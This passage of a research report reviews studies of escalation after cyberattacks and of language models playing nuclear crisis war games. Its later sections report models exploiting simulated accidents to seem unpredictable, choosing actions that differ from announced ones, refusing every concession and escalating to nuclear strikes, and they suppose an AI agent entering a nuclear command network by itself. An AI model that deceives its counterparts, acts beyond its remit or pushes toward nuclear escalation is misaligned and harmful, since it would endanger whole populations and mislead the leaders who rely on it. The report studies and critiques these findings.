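| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

The cause of the crisis made little difference. Among Russians, for example, the share who wanted to escalate was between 14% and 17% in all four versions. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, reported an earlier survey of 800 people that found slightly more support for conflict. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose an offensive response.

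Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis, an argument they developed with Whitt in the peer-reviewed study *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (2024). But the participants in their 2019 research made only one decision, at the start of a crisis in which no reactor had melted down. Even that decision could be dangerous, since Russian participants who wanted to escalate and could use cyber operations chose to attack the rival's nuclear command system more often than any other cyber operation.

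The experiment closest to the feared events concerned an attack on an American power plant. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies technology and war, described its design, which had nine scenarios, in slides published by NSI (2018), a US research company. The attackers used computers, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the effects included economic damage and loss of life. In 2019 Schneider and Sarah Kreps published the results of a survey experiment of this kind. Americans were less willing to support military retaliation after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they thought the damage was comparable.

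Deaths can weaken this reluctance. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed around 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of terrorist attacks on infrastructure. Viewers strongly supported retaliation for cyberattacks only if the attacks killed people, and anger explained this support better than fear did. In another experiment, Americans mostly wanted to answer a cyberattack in kind, but they supported harsher measures as casualties and economic damage rose. They also wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers.

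These results don't apply directly to a meltdown. Most of the deaths might come years later, but viewers would see families fleeing their homes, which could anger them as much as a list of the dead. If people learned that a company's AI had acted alone, they might direct some of their anger at the company.

The public doesn't make these decisions, though leaders pay attention to it. *The cyber spiral?*, a Stanford study, found that experienced practitioners, too, considered cyber operations less likely to escalate a conflict than traditional military action. It also found that people often misread their opponents, and underestimated their resolve more often than they overestimated it.

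*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game in which 580 players dealt with nuclear weapons that hackers could disable. Players who feared for their own weapons didn't rush to use them. The greater danger came from players who became more aggressive when they were confident they could disable the other side's arsenal. Players whose own weapons were vulnerable were also tempted to automate the decision to launch, or to hand it to subordinates in advance.

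### Why the next case could be different

No cyberattack has caused mass casualties, so governments' record of restraint after cyberattacks comes entirely from smaller events. Borghard and Lonergan's *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* offers an explanation for this restraint. A government that has been attacked may have no cyber operation ready to use in return and can't be sure what effect one would have, so an exchange of cyberattacks is less likely to escalate. But a government that had lost a city to fallout could retaliate with air strikes instead.

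Mass casualties can also lead to war with a country that did not carry out the attack. Less than four weeks after al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States began bombing Afghanistan, whose Taliban rulers were sheltering the group and had refused to hand over its leader. A government might face a similar attack if it refused to shut down a dangerous AI company. But most governments would have strong reasons to cooperate, because the AI could threaten them too.

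Judgements would be harder during an existing crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that academic studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. But it describes how, in a confrontation, a state could find an intruder in its networks, mistake ordinary spying for preparation for an attack, and strike first. The danger might be greatest if the intruder were in the system that commands the state's nuclear weapons. An AI agent that entered such a network by itself could cause the same mistake.

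*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calm periods because they give leaders a less threatening option than traditional force, but that the risk can change quickly as relations worsen. Fischerkeller, in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, is more sceptical of the reassuring research. He points out that two equally matched nuclear powers have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, so nobody has direct experience of how such a crisis would end.

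Even in a crisis, leaders would usually have more time to decide how to respond to a meltdown than to a missile warning. A missile can arrive within half an hour, and leaders may fear losing their own weapons if they wait. A damaged reactor doesn't threaten a country's ability to retaliate next month. The pressure to act at once would be much greater if leaders thought the meltdown was the start of a larger attack, or if a blackout had also cut off their communications.

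### AI advisers in simulated crises

Leaders in a hurry might ask an AI what to do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI could still influence those decisions by summarising the intelligence or drawing up the options.

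In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

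At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a full-scale nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The games included a version of the attribution problem. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the affected model knew that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some models decided to exploit them. One noted that its opponent might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an advantage.

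Deadlines also seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines had different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, a model that looks cautious in a test without a deadline may be less cautious in an emergency.

#### What the critics say

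Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise Payne's design but say such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use their weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a war.

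*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the rules of a war game may cause AI players to escalate. In League and Dawson's own game, AI players describing their moves freely found ways to avoid war over a border dispute, and did so again after one side received more nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right.

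All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's games, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and an accident introduced by the program raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals still count these as the model's behaviour. Payne explains this in his text, but a reader who looks only at the totals would get the wrong impression. The program never made a move less aggressive, so the accidents could only escalate the games.

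A larger set of tests had less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and their colleagues asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models chose to threaten to use them in 8% to 22% of their answers.

These figures are less far apart than they look, because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

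1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

or nearly half. That is still well below 95%, and real choices aren't independent, since one strike often provokes another. The calculation shows why a low rate for single answers isn't very reassuring if leaders consult a model throughout a long crisis.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, and there were no human answers for comparison.

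Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but added that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Tong Zhao, a security specialist at Princeton, told TechSpot that major powers use AI in war games, but that it's unclear how much they use it in real military decisions (*Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*).

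After a meltdown, an AI adviser might do the most harm while the cause was still uncertain. If it summarised weak evidence too confidently, leaders could already believe the plant had been attacked by the time anyone discussed retaliation. Payne's games identified the enemy from the start, and the multiple-choice questions were about what a country should do. A more relevant test would give a model a scenario with a damaged reactor, incomplete computer records and a rival's denial, and check whether it reported that the evidence didn't show who was responsible.
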